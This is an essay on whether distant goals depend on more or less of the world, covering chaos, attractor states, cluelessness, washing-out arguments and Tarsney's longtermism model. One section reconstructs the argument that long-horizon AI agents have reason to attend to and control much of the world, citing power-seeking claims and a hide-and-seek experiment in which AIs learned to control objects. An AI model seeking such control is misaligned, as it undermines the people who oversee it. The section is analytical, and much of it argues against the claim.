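# Washing out and attractor states: how much of the world a long-term goal depends on

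## What it means for a distant outcome to depend on something

The question of how much of the world a long-term goal depends on arises in moral philosophy, the theory of planning and the study of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that deals with how things change under fixed rules. A goal set a century ahead could depend on more of the world than a goal set a week ahead, because wars, inventions and changes of mind have time to reach whatever the goal is about. Proponents of the widening argument conclude from this that no long-term goal can stay narrow, and they apply the argument to advanced AI. But a distant goal could also depend on less, because most of what happens in an ordinary week leaves no trace that anyone could find a hundred years later. Philosophers speak of "washing out" when they claim that present actions stop mattering to the distant future. If they are right,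 a distant goal may depend on rather little of what goes on today.

A goal's time horizon is how far ahead its intended outcomes lie. Its causal footprint is everything in the world that its success depends on. Suppose a town council wants a bridge open to traffic next Tuesday. The footprint of that goal includes the weather over the next few days, the health of the repair crew and the delivery of some steel. If the council instead wants the town to have a working bridge in a hundred years, the crew's health this week seems to drop out, but the footprint now includes the town's future finances, the course of the river and whether people still cross rivers by road. Nobody can tell which list is longer just by looking. It is also unclear whether the crew's health really drops out, because "depends" has at least three meanings here.

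### Causal, predictive and decision dependence

A lottery draw illustrates the different meanings of "depend on". A person must choose a ticket before a machine tumbles numbered balls in a drum and releases a few.

The result depends causally on a thing if changing that thing would change the result. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal version of this test and uses it to analyse AI systems. In a model where each variable follows from its causes by some rule, the test is to replace one variable's rule with a fixed value, keep every other rule, and see what changes as a result. By this test, the draw depends on almost everything that touches the drum. A nudge to one ball changes its next collision, which changes two more paths, and soon every ball is somewhere it would not otherwise have been.

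Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated how fast uncertainty grows among idealised colliding balls. If balls of radius r travel a distance l between collisions, each collision multiplies an uncertainty in aim by about 1 + 2l/r. For billiards, with r about 3 centimetres and l about a metre, the factor is roughly 70. They found that the smallest uncertainty quantum mechanics permits, around 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, grows to the size of a ball in eight collisions. By then quantum uncertainty alone leaves open which ball is hit next. For bumper cars the figure was 25 collisions. A lottery drum is more crowded than a billiard table, so each collision multiplies the uncertainty by less, but the balls are lighter and collide a great many times before the draw.

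The result depends predictively on a thing if knowing it would change the forecast. Here the nudges count for nothing. Someone who learned that a technician had brushed against the drum at noon would still put the same odds on every number. The philosopher Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, argues that this is what distinguishes chaotic systems from other deterministic ones, where "deterministic" means that the present state fixes the whole future. Let p(B) be the probability of some event, and let p(B | A) be its probability given that the system lay in a region A of its possible states n steps earlier. In a chaotic system

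p(B | A) − p(B) → 0 as n grows,

for any event B and any region A of non-zero size. The condition on size matters a good deal. A region stands for a measurement, and no measurement pins a state down to a single point. So the past settles everything in such a system, and still any sufficiently old measurement is useless for prediction. Werndl lists systems of hard colliding spheres among those that mathematicians have either proved or conjectured to behave this way, and balls in a drum are a close relative.

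What counts as useless knowledge depends on what people can find out. *Unpredictability, information, and chaos* makes this point about thunderstorms in New Mexico, where the missing information exists in the initial data but chaos makes it very hard to obtain. A weather service that gathered much finer data could forecast a storm a day ahead. Predictive dependence, unlike causal dependence, is therefore relative to a forecaster.

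Finally, there is decision dependence: whether knowing or controlling a thing would change the best action. Everitt and colleagues make the knowledge half exact. A variable has "value of information" if an agent who sees it before choosing can reach a higher expected payoff than an agent who does not. With a million equally likely tickets, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance before the news about the technician and the same chance after it, so the news is worth nothing and no ticket becomes a better buy. (If winners share the jackpot, the one thing worth studying is which numbers other people like to pick, and that has no bearing on the balls at all.)

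Control needs a narrower definition, because a buyer who could set every nudge exactly could make any ticket win, and in that unlimited sense control over the nudges would be worth a fortune. Everitt and colleagues therefore define an instrumental control incentive, which requires a causal path from the agent's own decision, through the variable, to the payoff. The person at the kiosk has no such path that they could use. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, their diagrams show whether an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is. This limit matters over a century, because some causal path probably connects almost any act to almost any outcome.

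A cause can also lose its practical importance without chaos, when a known fact already captures its whole influence. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades. In their model, an applicant's race affects which high school the applicant attended, and the school affects the grade. Race is thus a cause of the grade, and knowing it would help a predictor that had no other information. Once the school is known, race adds nothing to the prediction, because it affects the grade only through the school. A planner may likewise be able to ignore a long history if some present fact captures everything in it that still matters.

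Much of the dispute over long-term goals comes from confusing these meanings. Causal dependence does not guarantee decision dependence, as the lottery shows. Even if nearly everything done today will alter something about the year 2126, it does not follow that anyone with a goal for 2126 has a stake in nearly everything. It is also a mistake to conclude that today's small acts will do nothing to 2126 from the fact that nobody can foresee their effects, as the brushed drum shows.

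### In fact and in expectation

Philosophers distinguish an option's ex ante value, which is its expected value given what the chooser knows at the time, from its ex post value, which is the value it turns out to have. Before a lottery draw, all the tickets have the same ex ante value, but ex post one is worth a fortune and the rest are worth nothing.

An act's actual effects can be far larger than its effect on expected value, even when the act is trivial. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves follows the effects of stopping to help an old lady across the road. Both people then reach every later point of their journeys at a different moment, and they delay or hurry others by a few seconds. Some of those others were going to conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child goes on to do is then, in part, a consequence of stopping to help,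 so the act probably has effects far larger than the help itself. But the helper has no reason to think that stopping, rather than walking on, leads to the better of the two possible children. Greaves argues that such effects add exactly zero to the difference in expected value between stopping and walking on, so the choice depends on the foreseeable good of helping.

The philosopher Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* describes longtermism as roughly the thesis that, across a wide range of decisions, the best option is whichever is best for the long-term future. Cluelessness is the worry that people may have no idea which of two acts is better, because most consequences of any act are unpredictable.

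Longtermists mostly argue about the expected value of acts. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) takes the "far future" to begin about 100 years after the decision, and says that its thesis concerns ex ante value and is not directly about actual effects. Thorstad, who thinks longtermism applies to fewer decisions than its supporters suppose, also addresses the ex ante version. He notes that people generally find the ex post version, which concerns actual effects, easier to accept, since many acts may well change the course of history without anyone being able to see how. Showing that small acts have lasting effects therefore does not, by itself, support the version that longtermists defend.

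### Two toy systems

Whether a difference lasts depends on how the world works, regardless of what anyone can foresee. Two simple systems show how the answer can vary. A system's state is the set of values of all its variables at one moment, and its trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through over time.

Take a single quantity with a normal level, and suppose that at each step it keeps 90% of its deviation from that level. If the deviation starts at x₀, then after n steps it is

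xₙ = 0.9ⁿ x₀.

If a quantity keeps 90% of its deviation at each step, about 35% is left after 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50. The relaxation time is roughly how long a system takes to lose most of the effect of a disturbance. By convention, it is the time a deviation takes to fall to 1/e, or 37%, of its starting size, which here is −1/ln 0.9, or about 9.5 steps. Whether 50 steps is a long horizon depends on the relaxation time. If the quantity kept 99% of its deviation at each step instead, the relaxation time would be about 100 steps, and about 60% of the disturbance would remain after 50.

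In such a system, making an early push larger does little to preserve its effect until a distant date. The effect of a push a thousand times as large stays above any given threshold for only about 66 steps longer. If independent random shocks of the same typical size also strike at every step, the last 20 steps before a target date account for about 98.5% of the variance in the quantity on that date, whether the date is 50 steps ahead or 5,000. Lengthening the horizon therefore moves the footprint of a goal about this quantity later without making it noticeably bigger.

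The other system is a ball on a surface with two valleys and a ridge between them. *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) uses it to introduce the same ideas to neuroscientists. The ball's state is its position and velocity. Friction drains its energy, so it comes to rest at the bottom of one of the valleys, unless it starts balanced exactly on top of the ridge. Each valley bottom is an attractor, which is a state or set of states that a system moves towards from many starting points and then stays in. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up there.

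If friction is so heavy that the ball's velocity hardly matters, a simple equation for its position x is

dx/dt = x − x³.

The valley bottoms are at −1 and +1, and the ridge is at 0. The ball starts at rest at −1. If a push carries it to −0.5, or even to −0.01, it rolls back, and after a while its position shows almost no trace of the push. If a push carries it to +0.01, it rolls on to +1. The last two pushes move the ball to points only 0.02 units apart, but the places where it comes to rest are 2 units apart. Someone who wants the ball in the left-hand valley at some distant date can ignore nearly every push in its history, but the few that carry it across the ridge determine which valley it ends up in.

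Some real systems seem to work like this. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) reviews the evidence for lakes, reefs and forests. A shallow lake can be clear, with rooted plants that hold down the sediment and suppress algae, or murky, with algae that shade the plants out. Each condition sustains itself. Ecologists still argue over particular lakes, partly because a slow passing phase looks much like a stable state in only a few decades of records.

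That confusion has a counterpart in the toy system. Rossi and colleagues imagine a small demon that keeps kicking the ball in random directions with random strength. The ball then stays near the bottom of one valley, often for a very long time, until a run of kicks carries it over the ridge. The weaker the kicks, the longer the average wait. Strictly speaking, neither valley is an attractor any more, since the ball never stays for good. But a valley that holds the ball for ten thousand years can be treated as an attractor for a goal a century ahead, unlike one that holds it for a decade.

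An attractor can also be a loop, or a set on which the motion is chaotic. Werndl discusses the standard example, a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Trajectories that start near the attractor all approach it, so it is easy to predict that the system will end up close to that set. It is harder to predict where on the set the system will be at a given moment, because two trajectories that start almost together eventually separate. The effect of a nudge therefore does not fade, even though the system has an attractor. A goal that the state should lie near the set does not depend on the nudge, but a goal about the exact state on a given day depends causally on nearly every earlier nudge.

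## The case that dependence widens with the time horizon

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI treat a long horizon and a wide reach as going together. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed. One is "scale", the ability to make choices that respond to effects over large distances and long time horizons. Ngo's example is an AI that runs a company, which would have to choose between actions by their worldwide consequences over years or decades. The example includes both distance and time but doesn't show that one brings the other. A person can have a long horizon without a wide reach, for instance when they plant an oak in their garden for their grandchildren.

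Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, comes closer to giving a reason. Reaching a distant target involves obstacles that nobody could list beforehand, so a system that reliably succeeds must be good at overcoming whatever gets in the way. If a longer period brings more kinds of obstacles, a distant goal depends on more kinds of things. But the same skill could equally let an agent ignore most of the world until some part of it interferes with its plans, because an agent that can repair its plans has less need to watch in advance for everything that might break them.

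*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) explains why an agent might come to control the things it depends on. Power helps with nearly any objective, almost by definition, so an agent that makes plans and understands how power works will usually have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the AIs learned strategies that relied on controlling the blocks and ramps. Agents can evidently come to care about things that aren't part of their goals. But a round of hide and seek is short, so the experiment isn't evidence that this tendency grows with the time horizon.

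None of these three texts gives the full argument that dependence widens with the time horizon. The version below is a reconstruction, intended to be as strong as possible.

1. Chains of physical, economic and social influence connect almost everything in the world to almost everything else.
2. Influences take time to travel along these chains, so a longer horizon lets more of them reach whatever the goal is about.
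3. Many influences do not shrink on the way, and some small differences grow into large ones.
4. Therefore, the further ahead an outcome lies, the more of the world it depends on.
5. An agent that wants an outcome has reason to attend to whatever the outcome depends on, and to control it where possible.
6. Therefore, the more distant an agent's goal, the more of the world the agent has reason to attend to and control.

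The first two premises are plausible enough. A bank failure on another continent is very unlikely to stop the town's bridge from opening next Tuesday, but over ten years it could raise the town's borrowing costs, drain the repair budget and leave the bridge closed. The number of places that can affect a goal stops growing once influences have had time to cross the world, but the number of events keeps growing. A goal for 2126 is exposed to every election, invention and flood between now and then.

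But these two premises alone do not imply that a footprint grows. Shocks also keep reaching the quantity that retains 90% of its deviation at each step, and there a longer horizon only replaces old influences with recent ones. The conclusion in step 4 therefore rests mostly on premise 3, and the two best supports for the widening argument both support that premise.

### Small differences that grow

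Lorenz found that in some systems a tiny difference between two starting states grows exponentially, at least until it is no longer tiny. If the difference starts at d₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days it is

d = d₀ × 2^(t/T).

Suppose that differences in temperature double every two days. A disturbance of a millionth of a degree then takes 20 doublings, or 40 days, to grow to one degree, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A disturbance a thousand times smaller takes only 20 days longer.

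The same formula also gives the smallest disturbance that can change the temperature by one degree t days ahead, which is 2^(−t/2) degrees. This is about a thirtieth of a degree for a goal ten days ahead and about a millionth of a degree for a goal 40 days ahead. Every two days added to the horizon halve this threshold, so a goal further ahead depends on more disturbances.

The two states stop diverging once they differ as much as any two ordinary days. Their divergence also need not affect averages over many years. The argument from Lorenz therefore applies to a town that wants a dry afternoon for next summer's fair, but perhaps not to one that wants a normal amount of rain over the next decade.

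### Who gets born

The second support extends this sensitivity to human history. In his 2000 paper "Consequentialism and Cluelessness", the philosopher James Lenman pointed to systems that react strongly to small changes in starting conditions, and argued that acts which affect who is born typically have massive consequences that nobody can trace. In Greaves's story of the old lady, a delay of a few seconds was enough to change who was born, and Greaves adds that the number of identities affected probably rises with each generation.

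Shiller's (2021) *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes a story that Lenman uses to make this point. A hundred years before the birth of Jesus, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman, Angie, who becomes an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Hitler's victims are therefore also, in a sense, victims of Richard's decision to spare her.

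In a population of steady size, people have on average two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, so one changed birth leads to about 2ⁿ changed births n generations later. If family lines never merged, descent alone would replace a population as large as today's with different people in 33 generations, or roughly 900 years. Lines do merge, which slows the process. But the changed people also delay or hurry strangers, which changes when those strangers conceive and speeds the process up a great deal.

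A single birth depends on two parents, four grandparents and so on. Shiller puts the number of ancestral links between Hitler and Angie's generation at around 2¹⁰⁰. That is vastly more than the number of people then alive, so Hitler must have descended from many of them by many routes. Shiller infers that most people of that era who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler. If someone in Angie's time had wanted a particular child to be born two thousand years later, that goal would have depended on most of the families around them.

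It also depended on people who had no descendants. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, calls a causal link "sensitive" if small changes in circumstances would break it. The link between a light switch and a lamp is fairly insensitive, because the switch works regardless of the weather or the mood of the people in the room. The link between helping the old lady and the existence of a particular child is extremely sensitive, because it holds only if countless other people in that day's traffic also do exactly what they did. Friederich concludes that it is arbitrary to single out the helper as the cause, and that nobody should hold the helper responsible. But the same observation supports the argument that dependence widens with time, because if the child's existence depends on the helper's pause, it depends just as much on what all those other people did.

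One objection is that such remote effects are not effects of the original act. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* observe that people ordinarily treat a causal chain as broken when someone else's voluntary act intervenes. That intervention may matter for blame, but the remote effects still depend causally on the original act.

Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to answer another objection, that the good and bad in all these changed lives will balance. Suppose that each changed effect adds or removes one unit of value, with equal probability and independently of the rest. The expected size of the total gain or loss then grows in proportion to the square root of the number of effects. A hundred effects leave an average gap of about 8 units between the two futures, and ten thousand leave one of about 80. Many of the effects cancel, but the expected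 gap still grows.

### Different people, similar futures

Greaves assumes determinism for simplicity, and Lenman also sets genuine chance aside. Shiller's reply begins by allowing for it. If some events happen by chance, an act leads to a huge collection of possible futures, each with some probability. The choice of act then matters if a different act would have led to a collection with different proportions of, say, democracies or genocides. Shiller measures this difference with a "probability shift", which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each kind of future's probabilities under the two acts. For example, the shift between a fair coin and one with a 60% chance of heads is 0.1.

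Shiller argues that for routine acts the shift is tiny. Such an act influences the distant future only through coincidences, which don't tend to favour one kind of future over another. Every later event can also redirect history just as unpredictably. The futures that remain possible after the act should therefore resemble a random sample of those that were possible before it, and large random samples from the same population look alike.

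The samples would be large. Shiller guesses that the future could have about 10³¹ distinguishable levels of total value, while a single shuffled pack of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orderings. If each ordering led to a different future, and those futures were spread evenly, there would be about 10³⁶ of them at every level. The guess is rough, but the samples would still be large if it were off by many orders of magnitude. The claim that the sample is as good as random is much easier to doubt, and Shiller supports it with general considerations about history rather than data.

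Shiller illustrates the idea with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, the other coin replaces it for the next toss. The choice of starting coin changes the probability of heads by 0.96 on the first toss and by 0.96ⁿ on the nth. By the hundredth toss the difference is about 0.017. (Shiller's figure of less than 0.01 is correct for the shift from an even chance, which is half the difference between the two starts.) The effect of the first choice on the odds fades just as the effect of a push fades in a system that returns to its normal level.

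On this view, Richard's mercy made Hitler's birth possible, because Hitler had to descend from Angie, but it may have left the chance of some similar dictator almost unchanged. Thorstad relies on this point. He accepts that everyday acts may widely affect who exists, but doubts that they affect the future's value to a comparable degree.

Defenders of the widening argument can answer that all this depends on genuine chance, and Shiller admits that it is unclear whether any exists. In a deterministic world each act leads to exactly one future, and the future without Hitler might have had a very different twentieth century. This answer is weaker than it looks, because Albrecht and Phillips's estimate for billiard balls suggests that if quantum events involve genuine chance, it soon affects everyday life. Insisting that history would still in fact have turned out differently doesn't help either,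 because if chance is genuine, there may be no fact about how it would have turned out.

Shiller's conclusion covers only broad kinds of future, while many goals concern particulars. Someone may want their own family line to survive, or a certain company to be in the hands of its founder's descendants in 200 years. Shiller grants that a routine act can change the odds of a particular person's birth, so the range of things that goals like these depend on does widen quickly with the time horizon. If the goal is only that people should be free and well fed in 200 years, the effect of routine acts on who is born gives much less reason to expect this widening. Shiller holds that routine acts do not change the odds of such broad outcomes, though some special acts do.

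### From causes to reasons for action

Lorenz's result establishes causal dependence for goals about the exact state of a chaotic system, but predictive dependence only over short horizons. If errors double every two days, measurements a million times finer extend a forecast by just 40 days. Forecasting the temperature on a given day a century ahead would require knowing the present state to within about 10⁻⁵⁵⁰⁰ of a degree, a precision no instrument could reach, however intelligent its user.

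The identity argument also establishes causal dependence. In a deterministic world, that dependence could extend to almost any feature of the distant future, while in an indeterministic world it extends mainly to outcomes that involve particular people. The argument does not establish predictive dependence, because learning that a stranger paused at the kerb this morning would not change anyone's forecast for 2126. Nor does it establish decision dependence, because on Greaves's account unforeseeable effects of this kind add nothing to the difference in expected value between two acts.

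Premise 5 is therefore too strong. An outcome's causal dependence on something gives an agent a reason to attend to that thing only if the agent can foresee or influence which way it will push the outcome. A defender could restrict the premise to things an agent can foresee or influence. The conclusion would then follow only if the number of those things also grew with the horizon, and neither exponential error growth nor the identity argument gives any reason to think it does.

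## The case that most effects fade or cancel out

Philosophers asked whether present acts matter to the distant future long before anyone spoke of longtermism. In the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) judged acts by their total results throughout an infinite future, most of which nobody can foresee. Moore thought that no sensible person relies on a forecast beyond a few centuries. Anyone who compares two acts by their foreseeable results therefore assumes that the remaining results will not usually reverse the comparison. Moore considered this a large assumption, and held that without it nobody has grounds for calling one act even probably better than another.

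Moore tentatively defended the view that an act's effects fade with time. He argued that as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whichever act the person had chosen. An act first makes a prominent change in a small area, and later makes only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". Most things of great value or harm are prominent, so the late effects probably count for little. In most cases, Moore wrote, "it will be all the same a hundred years hence". He admitted that this still needed proof, which would have to show how time neutralises an event's effects.

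Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, compared an act's remote effects to ripples on a pond, which shrink as they spread. Smart saw that the comparison fails for Adam and Eve, whose decision about whether to have a child is a choice between the end of the human race and a limitless line of descendants. For an ordinary couple, however, Smart assumed that ecological forces will determine the size of the future population, so if this couple has no descendants, other people will have more. There is also no reason to think that one couple's descendants will be happier than another's. Smart found it plausible that remote effects fade but did not know how to prove it.

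### Two claims under one name

Smart makes two separate arguments about the ordinary couple. The first is that the population returns to the size it would have had anyway, so the couple's effect on its size fades. But the future still contains different people, and that difference lasts. Smart's second argument, from cancellation, is that this difference can be dismissed because nobody can tell whether it is for the better. Elsewhere Smart combines the two, assuming that remote results become "negligible or such as to cancel one another out".

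"Washing out" has covered both the claim that effects fade and the claim that they cancel out ever since, though the two claims fail under different conditions. Better knowledge can undo cancellation, because someone who could trace every collision in a lottery drum would no longer think a nudge was as likely to help one ticket as another. But it can't restore the effect of a push on a system that has already returned to its normal level.

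Moore's defence does not show that effects fade. Shiller points out that an event, such as a child's birth, can result from a great many acts and still be highly sensitive to each of them. Moore wrote when little was known about genetics, and may not have seen how changes in who is born multiply.

A random walk also shows the gap in Moore's reasoning. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines that the quality of a society's moral values moves one step up or down at random in each period. If someone pushes it up a step today, its expected position is one step higher at every later time. After thousands of periods, the random steps will typically have moved it much further than one step, so the push explains almost nothing about where the society has ended up, even though its effect has not faded. An effect fades only if something pulls the system back or resets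 it. Moore's observation that later events depend on ever more circumstances shows that one act's share of the explanation shrinks, which is a weaker claim than that the act's effect fades.

The case for cancellation also has difficulties. Greaves holds that unforeseeable effects balance only in expectation, and the argument for this depends on a principle of indifference, under which people should give two possibilities equal probability when they have no more evidence for one than for the other. Lenman had objected that this principle is false, and in its unrestricted form it does lead to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, knowing only that each cover has a single colour. Under the principle, the probability of red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are the ten colours a cover might have.

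The case of the old lady at the kerb seems to avoid this problem, because the two hypotheses about which act leads to the better child are exactly symmetrical. Giving one of them a probability of 90% would be arbitrary.

But Greaves thinks that many important choices lack this symmetry, because there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A charity that hands out bed nets prevents malaria deaths, but it may also change population size, economic growth and government services. Each of these effects could be good or bad for later generations, through mechanisms that economists can describe, so the principle of indifference does not apply. The argument from cancellation therefore works better for accidental effects, such as who gets delayed at a crossing, than for the side effects of a deliberate policy.

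### Too little power or too little knowledge

Tarsney also distinguishes two ways of doubting that anyone can improve the distant future. The "control challenge" is that no available act would improve it much, even if people knew the objective chances of every outcome. The "epistemic challenge" is that such acts may exist, but people cannot tell them apart from useless or harmful ones.

Suppose a reform gives a country an independent judiciary. Someone making the control challenge might say that political forces will almost certainly restore the old arrangement, or that another government would soon have made the same reform. Someone making the epistemic challenge might say that the right constitutional safeguards would preserve the reform for a thousand years, but that nobody knows which safeguards those are. Tarsney finds the epistemic challenge more plausible, because an agent who knew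 the chances of every outcome could almost certainly find some way to do lasting good.

This distinction is independent of the one between fading and cancellation. If a later government abolishes the independent judiciary, the reform's effect has faded, whether or not a safeguard the reformers missed could have saved it. A record of failed reforms does not show whether such a safeguard existed. How quickly effects fade may therefore depend partly on how much the people who cause them know.

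Thorstad lists three factors that limit how often long-term effects should decide a choice. The first is "rapid diminution". An act exhibits it if the probability of a long-term effect falls faster than the size of the effect grows. Despite its name, rapid diminution concerns how unlikely large effects are, not whether effects fade over time.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, gives an arithmetical example. Suppose that a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a trillion extra happy lives, a one-in-ten-trillion chance of leading to ten trillion, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the number of lives comes with a tenfold fall in probability, so each line of the list adds one expected life, and a long enough list can justify any expense. Now suppose that the first chance is one in ten quadrillion and that each tenfold increase makes the outcome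 20 times less likely. The expected lives are then

1/10,000 + 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + …,

which never exceeds 2/10,000 of a life, however long the list.

Thorstad argues that most acts resemble the second list because they have no large, lasting effects. Part of the evidence is research on historical shocks, including studies of bombed cities that recovered within decades. So Thorstad's main reason for believing in rapid diminution is that effects fade, although rapid diminution is not itself a claim about time.

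Thorstad uses "washing out" only for the second factor, cancellation. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, but might equally crash into the founder's chief opponent. In such cases a good effect is nearly as likely as a bad one of the same size, so much of the expected value cancels out. The Roman sacking of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, and historians still cannot say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad adds that researchers have tested few forecasts made even 20 or 30 years ahead, with mixed results, and that many professional forecasters refuse to predict centuries ahead.

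Thorstad borrows a formula from the economists Gabaix and Laibson to show how poor forecasts lead to cancellation. Before seeing any evidence, a person expects an act's long-term value to be zero, give or take some spread with variance σ². A forecast then predicts a value s, but the forecast contains random error with variance ε². If both spreads follow a bell curve, the person should expect a value of

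s / (1 + ε²/σ²).

When the error variance equals the original variance, the forecast counts for half of its face value. If the error variance grows in proportion to the time horizon and reaches this point at 50 years, a predicted benefit counts for about 9% of its face value at 500 years and about 1% at 5,000. This decline is slow enough that if the forecast predicts the same benefit every year forever, the discounted total still grows without limit, though more and more slowly. The total stays finite only if the error variance grows faster than in proportion to time. Noisy forecasts alone therefore do not necessarily make the distant future irrelevant to a decision.

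The third factor is "option unawareness". Perhaps treating 17 particular children for blindness, each on exactly the right day, would greatly improve the course of history. A donor with $5,000 choosing among half a dozen charities doesn't know this option exists. Most options have little foreseeable long-term value, so a short list will probably contain none with much, while a list of billions might contain several. This factor depends more on the chooser than on the world, so it would weaken for anyone able to search through many more options.

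Thorstad does not think the three factors always apply. They may be largely absent in the case of the Space Guard Survey, which cost $70 million and has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Its purpose was to help prevent human extinction, which no later generation could reverse.

### A billion years ahead

Schwitzgebel uses "washout" more broadly than Thorstad, to cover any argument that people cannot have a worthwhile foreseeable influence on the world more than a billion years from now. In one such argument, if the universe lasts forever and random fluctuations occasionally produce new galaxies, a person who raises a hand today will have infinitely many good and bad effects. For example, a photon that would otherwise have been elsewhere will eventually trigger an astronomer's instrument and change a career. The value of any act is then a finite sum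 plus infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Even a 0.1% probability that the universe is like this makes the act's expected value undefined.

This version undermines far more than longtermism. In Schwitzgebel's example, the method can no longer rank giving a million dollars to an effective charity above using the money to burn down a neighbour's house. Anyone who adds up all the effects of an act for ever needs to repair the method, even if they care little about the distant future. One repair is to ignore everything after the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains, but that still leaves trillions of years to consider. Schwitzgebel accepts that such a cutoff is reasonable, but replies that if ignorance justifies leaving out that part of the future, it might also justify a much earlier cutoff.

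Schwitzgebel's second argument supports that earlier cutoff with stories in which apparent disasters turn out well. In one, a nuclear war today has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but would frighten any survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving that period would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13.3%, without the war and 0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰, or 14.0%, with it. In another, humanity disappears peacefully and leaves the planet to dolphins, whose descendants flourish for a billion years. Schwitzgebel does not recommend either course, but argues that such stories are easy to invent and that nobody has a good way to judge them.

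This shows that confidence about the year one billion is misplaced, but Schwitzgebel needs a stronger conclusion. He acknowledges that if the odds were only 50.1% to 49.9% that survival is good, the enormous stakes could still favour trying to survive. His argument works only if the odds balance exactly or if no probabilities are appropriate at all, and a few opposing stories do not establish either.

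The third argument is that effects fade. If an act's intended benefit has a 50% chance of washing out in each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is one in 2 to the power of 10 million. Schwitzgebel also considers a more hopeful case, in which humanity has a 1% chance of reaching a very stable condition within 10,000 years, after which the risk of washout is only 1% per million years. Even if humanity reaches that condition, the chance that a benefit lasts for the rest of the billion years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. These figures make a strong case that the benefit will not last until year one billion, but they do not show that the years before then are negligible, because the benefit may last for millions of years before it disappears.

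### Growth against nullifying events

Tarsney's model adds up the benefits over all those years and compares two ways of spending $1 million. The near-term option is a public health programme in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life, according to figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell. The long-term option is pandemic research meant to raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. For this option, Tarsney counts only benefits after that date, which is t = 0 in the model.

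If the research prevents extinction, its effect lasts until a "nullifying event" occurs. A catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere. After either event, the state of the world no longer depends on whether humanity survived its first thousand years.

For a simpler case, suppose the town council builds the bridge. A flood has a 2% chance of destroying it each year, and a town without a bridge has a 3% chance each year of getting one anyway. Together, these possibilities shrink the difference that today's decision makes to the odds of having a bridge by 5% a year. After a century, less than 1% of that difference is left. The same rule applies to Shiller's two coins, where the chance of a switch is 2% in each direction and the difference shrinks by 4% per toss.

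If nullifying events occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the long-term option is therefore

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the amount by which the $1 million raises the chance of survival, and v(t) is how much better the world is per year at time t if civilisation exists. The verdict depends on how v(t) grows.

In the "steady state" version, humanity stays on Earth and v is constant. The integral is then about v/r, so a rate ten times lower makes the option ten times more valuable. In the "cubic growth" version, humanity settles other stars at a constant speed in all directions, so the volume of the settled region, and roughly its population, grows as t³. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all time is 6/r⁴, so for rates near the break-even point, a rate ten times lower makes the option about 10,000 times more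 valuable.

Tarsney chose most of the inputs to make the long-term option look bad. To estimate p, Tarsney assumes that all of humanity's work over the next thousand years, about 10¹⁶ hours, could raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, which gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney also assumes that Earth produces no more value per year than it does now, and that each settled star supports 300 million people on average. Tarsney admits that one assumption is less cautious, which is that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

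With these inputs, the long-term option is more valuable in the cubic growth version if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average. In the steady state version, r must be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. The table shows the long-term option's value as a multiple of the near-term option's for several values of r.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average wait | Cubic growth | Steady state |
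|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million years | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

The steady state threshold depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs, which make it look almost impossible to meet. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system one day supported a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the long-term option would be better as long as the rate were below about 0.006 a year. Tarsney considers a higher rate unlikely for a civilisation that has already lasted another thousand years.

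Tarsney expects the rate r to be higher for efforts to change institutions or values than for efforts to prevent extinction. This is because later generations can repeal a reform, or make it themselves if today's reformers fail, far more easily than they can undo an extinction. The model accounts only for fading, and it is built on the assumption that survival is good on balance, which Schwitzgebel's dolphin story calls into question.

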